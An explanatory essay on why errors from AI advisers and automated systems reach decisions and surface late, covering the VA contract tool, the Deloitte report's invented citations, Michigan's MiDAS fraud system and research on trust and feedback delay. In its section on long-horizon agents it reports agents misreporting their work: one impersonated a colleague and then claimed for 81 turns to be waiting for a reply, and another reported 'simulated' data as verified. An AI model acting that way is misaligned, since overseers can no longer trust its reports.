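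The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia acknowledged that it made mistakes, which he blamed partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", but added that VA staff had later corrected the wrong values and that nobody terminated a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". He told ProPublica that career experts responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials had all taken part in careful reviews.

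It is unclear how thorough those reviews were. VA employees said they sometimes had little time to justify keeping a service, and one recalled having just a few hours. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. But these accounts concern rounds of cuts before Lavingia arrived, so they are only indirect evidence of how staff treated his list.

The number of contracts the VA cancelled because of the tool is unknown. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The VA might have cancelled some of them anyway, because it had been cancelling contracts since February. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the VA's inspector general later counted 435 terminated contract actions worth about $1.1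 billion, but it mentions no finding about how many came from the tool. It also reports that on 21 February 2025, more than three weeks before Lavingia wrote the code, officials had to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours. The number of proposed terminations fell as the reviews continued, which suggests that human review can remove some mistakes even under severe pressure. The VA maintains that the cancellations did not harm veterans' care.

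The inspector general also found errors in the VA's own reporting that resemble the tool's. In May 2025 the VA told Congress that it had terminated contracts worth $120.9 billion. Its list valued one contract at more than $21 billion when it was worth about $74 million. A contracting official blamed a dashboard that had miscalculated the values. Military Times' account does not suggest that the dashboard used AI, so bad figures from ordinary software can evidently get just as far.

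### A missing minus sign

Recoding faults are easier to study, because researchers can prepare the same data correctly and compare the results. In July 2026, Nixon, Wright and colleagues did this in *Agentic coding without the cloud* with eight AI models small enough to run on consumer hardware. The models wrote scripts to produce 102 variables, such as income and ethnicity, from the raw files of Next Steps, a survey that has followed a group of people in England from age 14 to 32. The team then checked the output cell by cell against a dataset prepared by experienced researchers.

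Ministral 3 14B was the weakest model that produced usable output. It created 95% of the variables, but only 55% of those were correct. Its scripts ran without warnings and the data looked normal, so a manager who checked only that every column was present would have found almost nothing wrong.

One of the errors was in the income variable, where the model's script labelled a set of missing values as 1 instead of −1. Survey files often use negative numbers for missing answers so that analysts can recognise and exclude them, whereas a 1 looks like a real answer. At 32, people who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower than the others in the correct data, but £10.60 higher in the faulty data.

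A few miscoded blanks can reverse a result, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people who worked at age 19 earn an average of £500 a week at 32, and 100 who did not work at 19 earn an average of £540. Another ten people who did not work at 19 left the income question blank. If the analysis excludes those ten, the early workers earn £40 less than the others. If it places them in the lowest income band, at £10 a week, the others' average falls to about £492 and the early workers appear to earn about £8 more.

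The reversal in the real data is weaker than the two figures suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the faulty result runs from −£14.80 to £36.00, so a careful analyst would have reported no clear difference. In practice, the fault hid a real difference. It also roughly tripled the income gap between white and Black African participants, from £54 to £165.

Nixon and colleagues also used the same model's data to analyse body mass index. Two of the three results were identical to the true ones, and the third was very close. Someone who tested the file on a question about weight would have trusted all of it more, including the faulty incomes.

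Better models made fewer errors of this kind. With detailed instructions that spelled out the coding rules, Gemma 4 31B got 86% of its variables right and matched the true result in all six analyses. When the instructions named only the variables and their categories, as a busy manager's might, the best model got 63% right. Much of the shortfall came from how the models coded missing answers. Some of these mismatches may be defensible, since the short instructions did not explain how to code a refusal. People also make such errors. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found coding mistakes in a quarter of the papers it assessed from major economics and political science journals.

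### Queries that answer a different question

Even with clean data, an AI adviser can calculate something other than what the manager asked for. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, describe several ways this happens when an AI system translates a question into a database query. The system may group records by a similar but incorrect category, omit a requested filter, or start from the wrong population. For example, a hospital's system might select patients by the date of a visit when the question is about the date of diagnosis.

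Suppose a software company asks which of its two regions earns more per paying customer. The South sales office also serves 60 of the North's customers, who spend £36,000 in total, and both regions have free trial accounts. The table shows the intended calculation and one error of each type.

| Query | North | South | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the manager meant it | £50,000 ÷ 100 = £500 | £80,000 ÷ 200 = £400 | North |
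| Wrong grouping: by sales office, not customer's region | £14,000 ÷ 40 = £350 | £116,000 ÷ 260 = £446 | South |
| Missing filter: trial accounts included | £50,000 ÷ 200 = £250 | £80,000 ÷ 210 = £381 | South |
| Wrong population: only customers who pay by card | £15,000 ÷ 50 = £300 | £45,000 ÷ 100 = £450 | South |

All four queries run normally and return the name of a region. The adviser's explanation may not help either, because it can state that the figures exclude trial accounts when the query includes them. A reviewer has to see the query itself or use a tool that displays the choices in it.

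Dutta and Moharir tested a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 database questions. With a plain prompt, 84 of its queries ran without an error message, but 64 of those returned a wrong result. An automatic checker also rejected the calculation behind 11 of the 20 right answers. A faulty query can return the right answer by luck. For example, a query that fails to exclude trial accounts still gives the right answer in a quarter that had none, and the company might then reuse it in a quarter that had some.

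These rates are weak evidence about stronger systems. The set-up was deliberately simple, some questions have more than one valid query, and the checker rejects some correct calculations that it cannot match to the reference. Only 20 answers were right, so the true share of right answers with rejected calculations could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The test is better evidence that a query that runs without errors may still be wrong.

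### False results that agents reuse

In longer tasks, an AI agent's earlier results become inputs to its later work. If an agent wrongly records early on that a shop has no collection customers, every later comparison can use that zero. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced how such errors spread in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. In the main group of runs, the first error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the false information and reused it.

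The agents often had the information they needed to correct themselves. In 68 runs, the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but the response never fully removed the false information. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the mistake. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

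Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, so their figures do not show how often agents reuse false results in general. Successful runs may include many errors that agents corrected. Claude, an AI model, classified the runs, and nobody has yet checked its classifications against independent human ones for the full set of questions. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison. That is a loose match, although the human labels mark the decisive mistake and Claude was looking for the earliest one.

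### The Deloitte report

A summary can lose caveats and gain errors as it moves up a hierarchy. If it goes to another organisation, the errors look like expert work. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

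The faults entered at the very end. In a letter later released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its team had finished the review and then, while preparing it for publication, used AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff supplied the full list of sources for the citations. They checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. A team may well check formatting less closely than analysis, because it doesn't expect formatting to change the content.

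The client's check did not catch the errors either. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the footnotes and references. The list, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released, had nine entries about broken links and three about page numbers. Genuine references often have broken links too, so these were weak evidence that any works had been invented. The official would have had to look up the sources to find the invented ones.

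Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the false references because he knew the field. He read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her specialism. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, quotes him as saying the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". The reference looked normal, with a plausible title, a publisher, a year and page numbers. Rudge alerted the media, and the *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August.

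Deloitte first described the problem as a few titles that did not fully match their sources. Five days later, the newspaper pointed out that the report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. In September the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded that amount, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens party's account of a Senate hearing.

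Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings, while the department wrote that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. Deloitte's position is plausible for the parts of the review that examined computer code, which did not depend on legal scholarship. It is less plausible for the discussion of the court case, because the summary of the case was wrong. Whether or not the errors affected the findings, readers could not use the references to check the argument.

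The department put the report on its website, so other researchers, or AI advisers that search the web, could have picked up the false references from an official source. It is not known whether any did. The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025. It replaced that version with a further corrected one on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported in November that a Deloitte report for a government in Canada also contained fabricated research.

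## Why do the errors come to light so late?

Errors from bad inputs come to light late because an organisation has to wait for the results of its decisions, and then needs many results before it can tell a fault from bad luck. The false references in Deloitte's report became public within seven weeks of its date because a specialist could recognise them on sight. But a stale sales figure looks just like a current one, so the first sign of it may be a decision that turns out badly.

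The feedback delay is the time between a decision and the result that shows whether it was right. The detection delay, which is the time between a bad input entering use and someone recognising it, is usually longer because one bad result rarely proves that the input was bad.

### How long recognition takes

Suppose a company believes that its adviser is right 90% of the time. Then one of the adviser's data sources goes out of date, and its advice is right only 75% of the time, but nobody knows this. The company makes four decisions a month on this advice and learns the result of each one six months later.

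For the first six months after the fault, every result comes from a decision made before it, so the adviser's record looks as good as ever. Errors then become more frequent, but an adviser without the fault is also wrong one time in ten.

A wrong answer has a probability of 25% if the adviser is faulty and 10% if it is healthy, so each one multiplies the odds of a fault by 2.5. A right answer has a probability of 75% or 90%, so each one multiplies the odds by about 0.83. Statisticians often take the natural logarithm of these multipliers, because logarithms can be added up. The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If the fault is real, a quarter of the answers are wrong, and the average result provides

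0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.90) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.10) = −0.137 + 0.229 ≈ 0.092 nats

Suppose the managers start with even odds and want odds of 20 to 1 before they call it a fault. That takes ln(20), or about 3 nats of evidence, which is about 32 results. At four a month, those results take eight months to accumulate, and the first arrives only after six months, so the managers need about 14 months to recognise the fault. By then the company has made 56 decisions, about eight more of them wrong than it expected.

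The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Results needed | Detection delay | Decisions by then | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to 75%, results after six months | 32 | 14 months | 56 | 8 |
| The same, but results arrive at once | 32 | 8 months | 32 | 5 |
| Accuracy falls to 50% | 6 | 7½ months | 30 | 12 |
| Accuracy falls to 85% | 245 | 67 months | 269 | 13 |
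| Accuracy falls to 75%, but managers misjudge one result in five | 152 | 44 months | 176 | 26 |

Even if results came instantly, the company would still have to count them for eight months before it recognised the fault. A fall to 85% goes unrecognised for more than five years and causes slightly more extra errors in total than a fall to 50%, because the company stops the larger fault much sooner. The last row may be the most realistic, because business results also depend on prices, competitors and the weather, so managers will sometimes blame the market for bad advice or credit the adviser for good luck.

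Fourteen months is also only a typical figure. About 15% of the time, a faulty adviser makes five errors or fewer in its first 32 results, which leaves the odds slightly against a fault. Managers who start with odds of 20 to 1 against a fault need twice as much evidence, so they take about 22 months. Managers who look only at the adviser's lifetime average may take even longer. If the adviser had two good years before the fault, its average is still 86% after 32 results from the faulty period.

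People recognise a bad input sooner if they sort the results by data source. Suppose the stale source affects only a quarter of the decisions, and the adviser is right about 30% of those and 90% of the rest. Overall accuracy is again 75%, but three results from the affected group are enough to recognise the problem, and they arrive within about nine months. However, nobody sorts results by data source without first suspecting a source. Checking the source directly would not require waiting for results.

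### Results that never appear

The company in this example eventually sees the result of every decision, but many organisations see only some results. Suppose the adviser recommends which suppliers' proposals another company should accept, and that company accepts half. It sees how well the accepted suppliers deliver but never learns how the rejected ones would have performed. This is called selective feedback, meaning that the decision itself determines whether its result becomes visible.

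If errors are equally common among accepted and rejected proposals, the company now gets two results a month instead of four. It needs 16 months to collect 32 results, so it takes about 22 months to recognise the problem. By then it has made 88 decisions with about 13 extra errors. In roughly half of those errors, it rejected a good supplier and never found out that the supplier was good.

However, errors may not be spread evenly between good and bad proposals. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that a properly working adviser accepts 45 of every 50 good ones and 5 of every 50 bad ones. An out-of-date file could make the adviser too strict, for example by listing suppliers' renewed safety certificates as expired, or too lenient, by listing lapsed certificates as valid.

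| Per 100 proposals | Healthy | Too strict | Too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Right on all proposals | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Right on accepted proposals | 90% | 86% | 69% |
| Detection delay, from results alone | Not applicable | About 20 years | About 13 months |

Both faults reduce the adviser's accuracy equally, but the company can see most of the evidence for one and almost none for the other. A manager who reviewed the strict adviser's accepted suppliers would find nearly as good a record as before. The number of acceptances would be a better clue, because it falls from 50 to 35 in every hundred and can be counted without waiting for results. By the same 20-to-1 standard, that count alone would suggest a change after about 16 months, provided the proposals themselves had not become worse.

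Shop closures have the same asymmetry. If the retailer keeps a failing shop open, its accounts show the loss every quarter, but if it closes a shop worth keeping, they show the saved rent and not the profits the shop would have made.

### Five conversations with an adviser

These calculations assume that managers keep track of how often an adviser is right and update their beliefs correctly. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people adjusted to an AI adviser's accuracy only when someone told them the right answers.

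Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers noted whether the participant switched to its answer.

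In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The second repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no feedback. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had little confidence in answering, and the adviser was right about it half the time.

The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made it much harder for the adviser to persuade participants on the last question. Each participant had already answered that question correctly, with more confidence than any other (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback, and compared AI advisers with human ones. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI adviser's answer to the last question.

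| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students, sure of their answer | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: students, sure of their answer | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: online adults, sure of their answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

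Without feedback, a record of four wrong answers did not make the adviser any less persuasive. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be chance, as could the small differences in the second. With feedback, participants clearly distinguished good records from bad ones, though not perfectly. In the first experiment, people who had just learned that the adviser had been wrong four times in a row still followed it 61% of the time, even though they rated it as unreliable, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

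Feedback also had a drawback. In the third experiment, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of those who had received feedback to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. By the strategy standard, the participants may have behaved sensibly, since they had just learned that the adviser was right four times out of four. But it means that a confirmed good record makes people more likely to accept the first wrong answers after an input goes bad.

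In an exploratory analysis, students who received no feedback often resisted false claims during the first four conversations. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer 53% of the time and the always-right adviser's 83%. This resistance did not carry over to the last question, however. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Each regional manager might similarly override an adviser about the shops they know well but assume that it is right about all the others.

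Trust also seems to start high. In the fourth experiment, when participants and an AI adviser disagreed in their first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, participants adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record raised that figure only modestly, while feedback on poor advice mainly reduced reliance. An organisation that relies on staff to become suspicious by themselves therefore starts from a high level of acceptance.

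The experiments tested a much cruder fault than a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%. In the worked example, four errors in four results would give odds of 39 to 1 that something was wrong, so the feedback groups received stronger evidence in a few minutes than the company gathers in 14 months. The advisers also deliberately argued for their assigned answers, whereas an adviser with stale data would not usually argue especially hard for a false conclusion.

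Other features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to managers. The first three used students at one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback, so the evidence that people fail to adjust without it comes only from students. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and had five short conversations in one sitting. Over months, a manager might notice contradictions that a student could not. Feedback in the experiments was also either complete or absent, while most real feedback is partial. Jones and colleagues point out that business results often arrive late and depend on many factors besides the advice. The puzzle-solvers who became better at rejecting wrong advice had immediate feedback, which few boards get.

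### How delay teaches the wrong lesson

Delay can also persuade managers that a harmful policy works. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, studied this with computer simulations. An earlier conference version, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* by the same three researchers, gives the example of a plant manager who divides workers' time between production, maintenance and process improvement. Extra hours of production raise output almost at once, maintenance takes longer to have an effect, and process improvement takes longer still. In the model, output at time t is

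output(t) = A₁(t − T₁)^α₁ × A₂(t − T₂)^α₂ × A₃(t − T₃)^α₃

Here A is the time spent on each activity, T is how long that activity takes to affect output, and the exponents α, which add up to 1, set each activity's importance. The manager tries to learn the best division of time from experience, but may be wrong about the delays.

The researchers made the problem as easy as they could, with one best allocation that never changes and output that improves smoothly as the allocation approaches it. They then tried four ways of learning. The simplest did more of whatever had gone well before. Another tried small random changes and kept those that helped, and a third looked for correlations between each activity and output. The most sophisticated started with the true form of the equation and estimated the missing numbers by regression.

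All four methods found the best allocation when there were no delays or the manager judged the delays correctly. When the manager misjudged them, learning slowed sharply, and in many cases the manager kept switching between allocations or settled on a poor one. More sophisticated reasoning did not remove the problem. In the conference version, the manager could come to believe that the poor result was the best possible.

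Errors come to light late when managers misjudge how long decisions take to produce results, because they then attribute the results to the wrong decisions. Suppose a company switches its adviser to a new data source in January and expects results within three months, but they take six. In April it reviews the latest results and finds nothing wrong. Those results come from decisions made the previous October with the old data, so the company has approved the new source without testing it. When the errors do appear in July, managers will probably look for something that changed in the spring.

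The simulations grew out of fieldwork in a manufacturing company, where Repenning and Sterman had found real managers making the plant manager's mistake. When managers pressed staff to work harder, output rose quickly as workers cut back on maintenance and improvement. Equipment became less reliable only later. Managers concluded that pressure worked and that the workers were lazy, even though working on improvements produced better results.

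Longer delays also leave more possible explanations for each result. *Effect of delays on complexity of organizational learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) found in simulations that learning grows exponentially more complex as the delay lengthens. If a company chooses one of three policies every quarter and today's profit depends on the last four choices, there are 81 possible sequences of choices behind it. If profit depends on the last eight, there are 6,561. The simulated organisations also gave up good long-term strategies too early because the first steps towards them looked unrewarding.

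An organisation that gives up a strategy stops getting evidence about it, which is another form of selective feedback. Organisation researchers call a version of this the "hot stove effect", from the title of a 2001 paper by Denrell and March. Someone who avoids an option after one bad experience never finds out whether the experience was typical.

Experiments with people support part of the theory. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020), members of the public and experienced managers ran a simulated service firm. Longer delays led both groups towards strategies with quick returns, even when other strategies were better in the long run. Managers also held more firmly to their initial beliefs, and did worse than the public when those beliefs did not fit the simulated business.

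*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a conference paper, reports an experiment of this kind. Participants set pay and the organisation of work for 24 simulated quarters, and repeated this four times. One strategy kept wages and training costs low. The other invested in skilled staff and was 50% more profitable, but profits fell before they rose. The researchers randomly varied the length of the delay and whether profits also fluctuated by chance, then asked participants for a final choice of strategy. Of 859 people recruited online, 249 passed a strict screening test and completed the task attentively.

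Participants who faced longer delays chose strategies closer to the cheap one and earned less. Random fluctuations in profit also reduced performance when delays were short, but with long delays participants learned so poorly that the fluctuations made no significant difference. Given the screening, ordinary participants would probably have done no better. Everyone also had four complete runs in which to learn, whereas a company gets one.

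None of this research involved AI advisers, but a decision based on one can have the same pattern of early gains and later losses. The retailer saves analysts' time in the first week and rent in the first months after the closures. Lost online orders show up two quarters later. Until then, the directors have good reason to think the adviser worked, and may use it for the next decision. Their experience as managers may not help if they firmly believe that a shop's value lies in its own sales.

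### Michigan's fraud accusations

In Michigan, the people who made the decisions saw the gains from an automated system, while its errors harmed others. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by claimants. MiDAS predates large language models and followed fixed rules. In many cases it decided alone, so it was not always an adviser in the sense used here, but its errors took years to come fully to light.

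Some of the errors began with the data. An opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS cross-checked claimants' records for discrepancies and used "income-spreading". Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility was decided week by week. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spreading the correct quarterly total over all 13 weeks gives a false wage of $600 for every week, including those without work.

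According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, the software also found fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. Many people had good reasons for not replying. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the case of Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled that he had been ineligible, and it later demanded more than $8,000. It had sent the notices to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended.

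Broe appealed in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected the appeal as too late. It ruled in his favour on 4 November 2015, nearly 16 months after its first decision. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but it still took his tax refund in June 2015. He waited almost ten months before the agency declared its findings void that September, three weeks after he had sued. The agency returned the money in both cases.

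For other claimants the damage was permanent or nearly so. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost wages, cars and homes, and who still fail credit checks. Meanwhile, the agency's fund of penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Lawmakers had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Some of the money may have come from real fraud, but a manager who watched the fund would have thought the system was working.

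The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, about 22 months into the period it later reviewed. It took much longer to establish the scale of the error. In December 2016, Michigan Public reported that a review of some of the cases had found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all the cases that nobody had appealed.

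| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these amount to about 44,000 reversals. The lower rate for investigated cases suggests that human review removed some errors, although the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud.

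The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The claimants' lawsuit continued until January 2024, when a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, almost nine years after they began seeking redress. In the separate federal case, the appeal court ruled for the agency supervisors who ran the system because the procedures had not violated any clearly established law, so the supervisors did not have to pay for its errors.

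Public agencies are now trying newer AI systems on similar work. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado has piloted tools to help officials decide unemployment claims, and that New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information at the start of a claim. Leaving the decision to an official should reduce the number of false accusations, but the official still won't suffer the consequences when one is made.

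Selective feedback was extreme in Michigan. The agency learned that an accusation was false mainly when the claimant contested it, and appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Even a successful appeal may not have alarmed the agency, since judges reversed or changed its decision in 41% of all the cases they heard in the year to September 2016, often because new facts emerged at the hearing.

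A shortage of results cannot explain the whole delay. Appeals take months, and the people who appeal are not typical. But the agency could have reopened files at any time without waiting for an appeal, and with error rates this high, a few dozen chosen at random would have exposed the fault.

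## What decides whether an organisation corrects the error?

An organisation corrects an error from a bad input only if someone notices it, can safely speak up, and the warning reaches a person with the authority to change the decision while they can still reverse it. Michigan's unemployment agency could have noticed its error by reopening a few dozen files. Other organisations fail at a later step, after someone knows that something is wrong.

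Because all four conditions have to hold, a company can improve one of them a great deal and gain very little. Suppose the retailer's adviser works from a bad file. There is a 90% chance that someone in the company notices, a 50% chance that this person speaks up, a 60% chance that the warning then reaches a director, and a 40% chance that the director can still stop the closures. The chance of a correction is

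0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 11%

Perfect detection would raise this only to 12%. Doubling the chance that the closures are still reversible would raise it to about 22%.

People who could notice an error may also let it stand because it came from an AI system. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed students' work alongside a deliberately wrong score, which was labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* puts the sample at more than 1,300 teachers. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks ended up 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human label. For example, if they left an error of five marks under the human label, they would leave one of about six under the AI label. The effect is modest, and the marks alone don't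 show whether teachers missed the error or saw it and deferred.

### How doubts drop out of a recommendation

A doubt can disappear on its way to the board without anyone suppressing it. Suppose the retailer's analyst had known that the sales file omitted collection orders, and had said so in a note attached to the adviser's ranking. The table shows how the note's wording might change on its way to the board.

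| Document | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note | On till sales alone, these fifteen shops earn least. Collection orders are missing and could take four shops off the list. | Nothing |
| AI summary of the note | These fifteen shops earn least on till sales, though online orders may affect some rankings. | Which shops are in doubt, and that the data is missing |
| Manager's briefing | Two years of sales data identify the fifteen least profitable shops. | The limit to till sales |
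| Board paper | We recommend closing the fifteen least profitable shops. | Any sign of how the ranking came about |

Each edit is reasonable for a writer short of space, but the board cannot tell that four shops may be on the list by mistake.

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, uses "qualification attrition" to mean the loss or weakening of assumptions, uncertainties, conditions or dissent as one document turns into the next. Hill calls the result a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between what a decision rests on and what the person approving it can find out, understand and challenge.

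Shortening a document does not have to cause this. Advice to close eleven shops now and check collection orders at the other four fits in a single line, while a fifty-page report could bury the condition about those four in an appendix. The process is older than AI, but Hill worries that AI systems produce more of these intermediate documents, produce them faster and make each one look complete.

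Hill's September 2026 paper is theoretical and contains no data. The first of its four propositions is that losing more caveats widens the gap, even when everyone involved is competent. This is nearly true by definition, unless approvers learn the missing caveats another way, such as by phoning the analyst. The second proposition, which is easier to disprove, is that a wider gap makes poorly supported decisions more likely, even when the analysis is equally good and each person has relied on the AI system to the right degree.

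Hill's other two propositions concern remedies. Hill expects an independent challenge to preserve more caveats than extra outputs based on the same premises would. For instance, a second AI summary of the retailer's file would not restore the collection orders, but a call to the collections manager might. Hill also expects adding another human signatory to achieve less than giving the existing signatory the missing caveats and real power to refuse.

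An experiment could test the second proposition by giving executives the same analysis with or without its caveats. Researchers could also follow real recommendations through their drafts, record where each caveat disappears, and ask the people who approved the recommendations what conditions they depended on. The comparison should include documents that people summarised without AI, because a good AI system may well keep more caveats than a manager who has an hour to write a one-page summary. Hill accepts that if the gap explains nothing beyond the quality of the analysis, the reliance on it and the ordinary decision process, the theory is only a useful synthesis of earlier work.

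The theory would not explain the retailer's original mistake. Nobody who worked on that analysis knew about the missing orders, so no caveat could have been lost.

### What it costs to disagree

An employee who knows better than an AI adviser may still lose money by overriding it. Researchers at ESMT Berlin and the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management studied this in a laboratory experiment, which the press covered in January 2025 (Workplace Journal, *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct*). One participant either followed or overrode a model's recommendation, and another, acting as the manager, then set that participant's bonus. Some managers could see all of the recommendations, some only one and some none (ResponseSource press release, *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*).

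In an experiment, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who overrode the AI system, even when the override was the better decision and led to a better result. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that managers were especially likely to do this when the decision ended badly. The press release describes "a huge over-reliance" but does not give the size of the penalty or the number of participants. The experiment is therefore evidence that such a penalty exists, but how much it matters is unclear without knowing its size.

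A hypothetical bonus scheme shows how a penalty could change behaviour. The employee chooses between two options, so overriding wrong advice leads to the right choice.

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employee followed it | £1,000 | £600 |
| Employee overrode it | £200 | £900 |

If q is the probability that the advice is wrong, following it pays the employee £1,000 − £400q on average and overriding it pays £200 + £700q, so overriding pays more only when q is above about 73%. If both kinds of mistake cost the company the same, it does better on average with an override whenever q is above 50%, but an employee who is 65% sure that the advice is wrong will still follow it.

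Most of this distortion comes from the £200. If the manager paid the full £1,000 for a successful override, the employee would still need to be 67% sure. If the manager instead treated a failed override like any other mistake and paid £600, the employee would need to be only 57% sure.

Bail decisions provide some evidence from outside the laboratory that following a recommendation protects people from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with "reputational cover", meaning that a judge who releases a defendant can point to the recommendation if that person is later arrested for a violent crime. The recommendations may also have persuaded some judges.

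Managers have some reason to distrust overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A manager who knows only that an employee overrode good software might reasonably expect a mistake. But penalising every override also deters the few people who have information the software lacks.

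The ESMT and Frankfurt experiment measured overrides, but most employees who spot a bad input can only give a warning. A warning can still delay a project, and its benefits are hard to prove, even though it ought to be safer than an override because it leaves the decision with the manager. If the retailer's collections manager had persuaded the board to keep a shop open, everyone would have seen the delay, but nobody would have seen the online orders that the closure would have lost. Staff who have watched colleagues lose bonuses over justified overrides may therefore also keep quiet about their doubts, although the experiment did not test this.

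### Withdrawing an announced decision

Even when a warning reaches the right person, that person may defend the decision because they made it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play a company's financial vice-president. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two.

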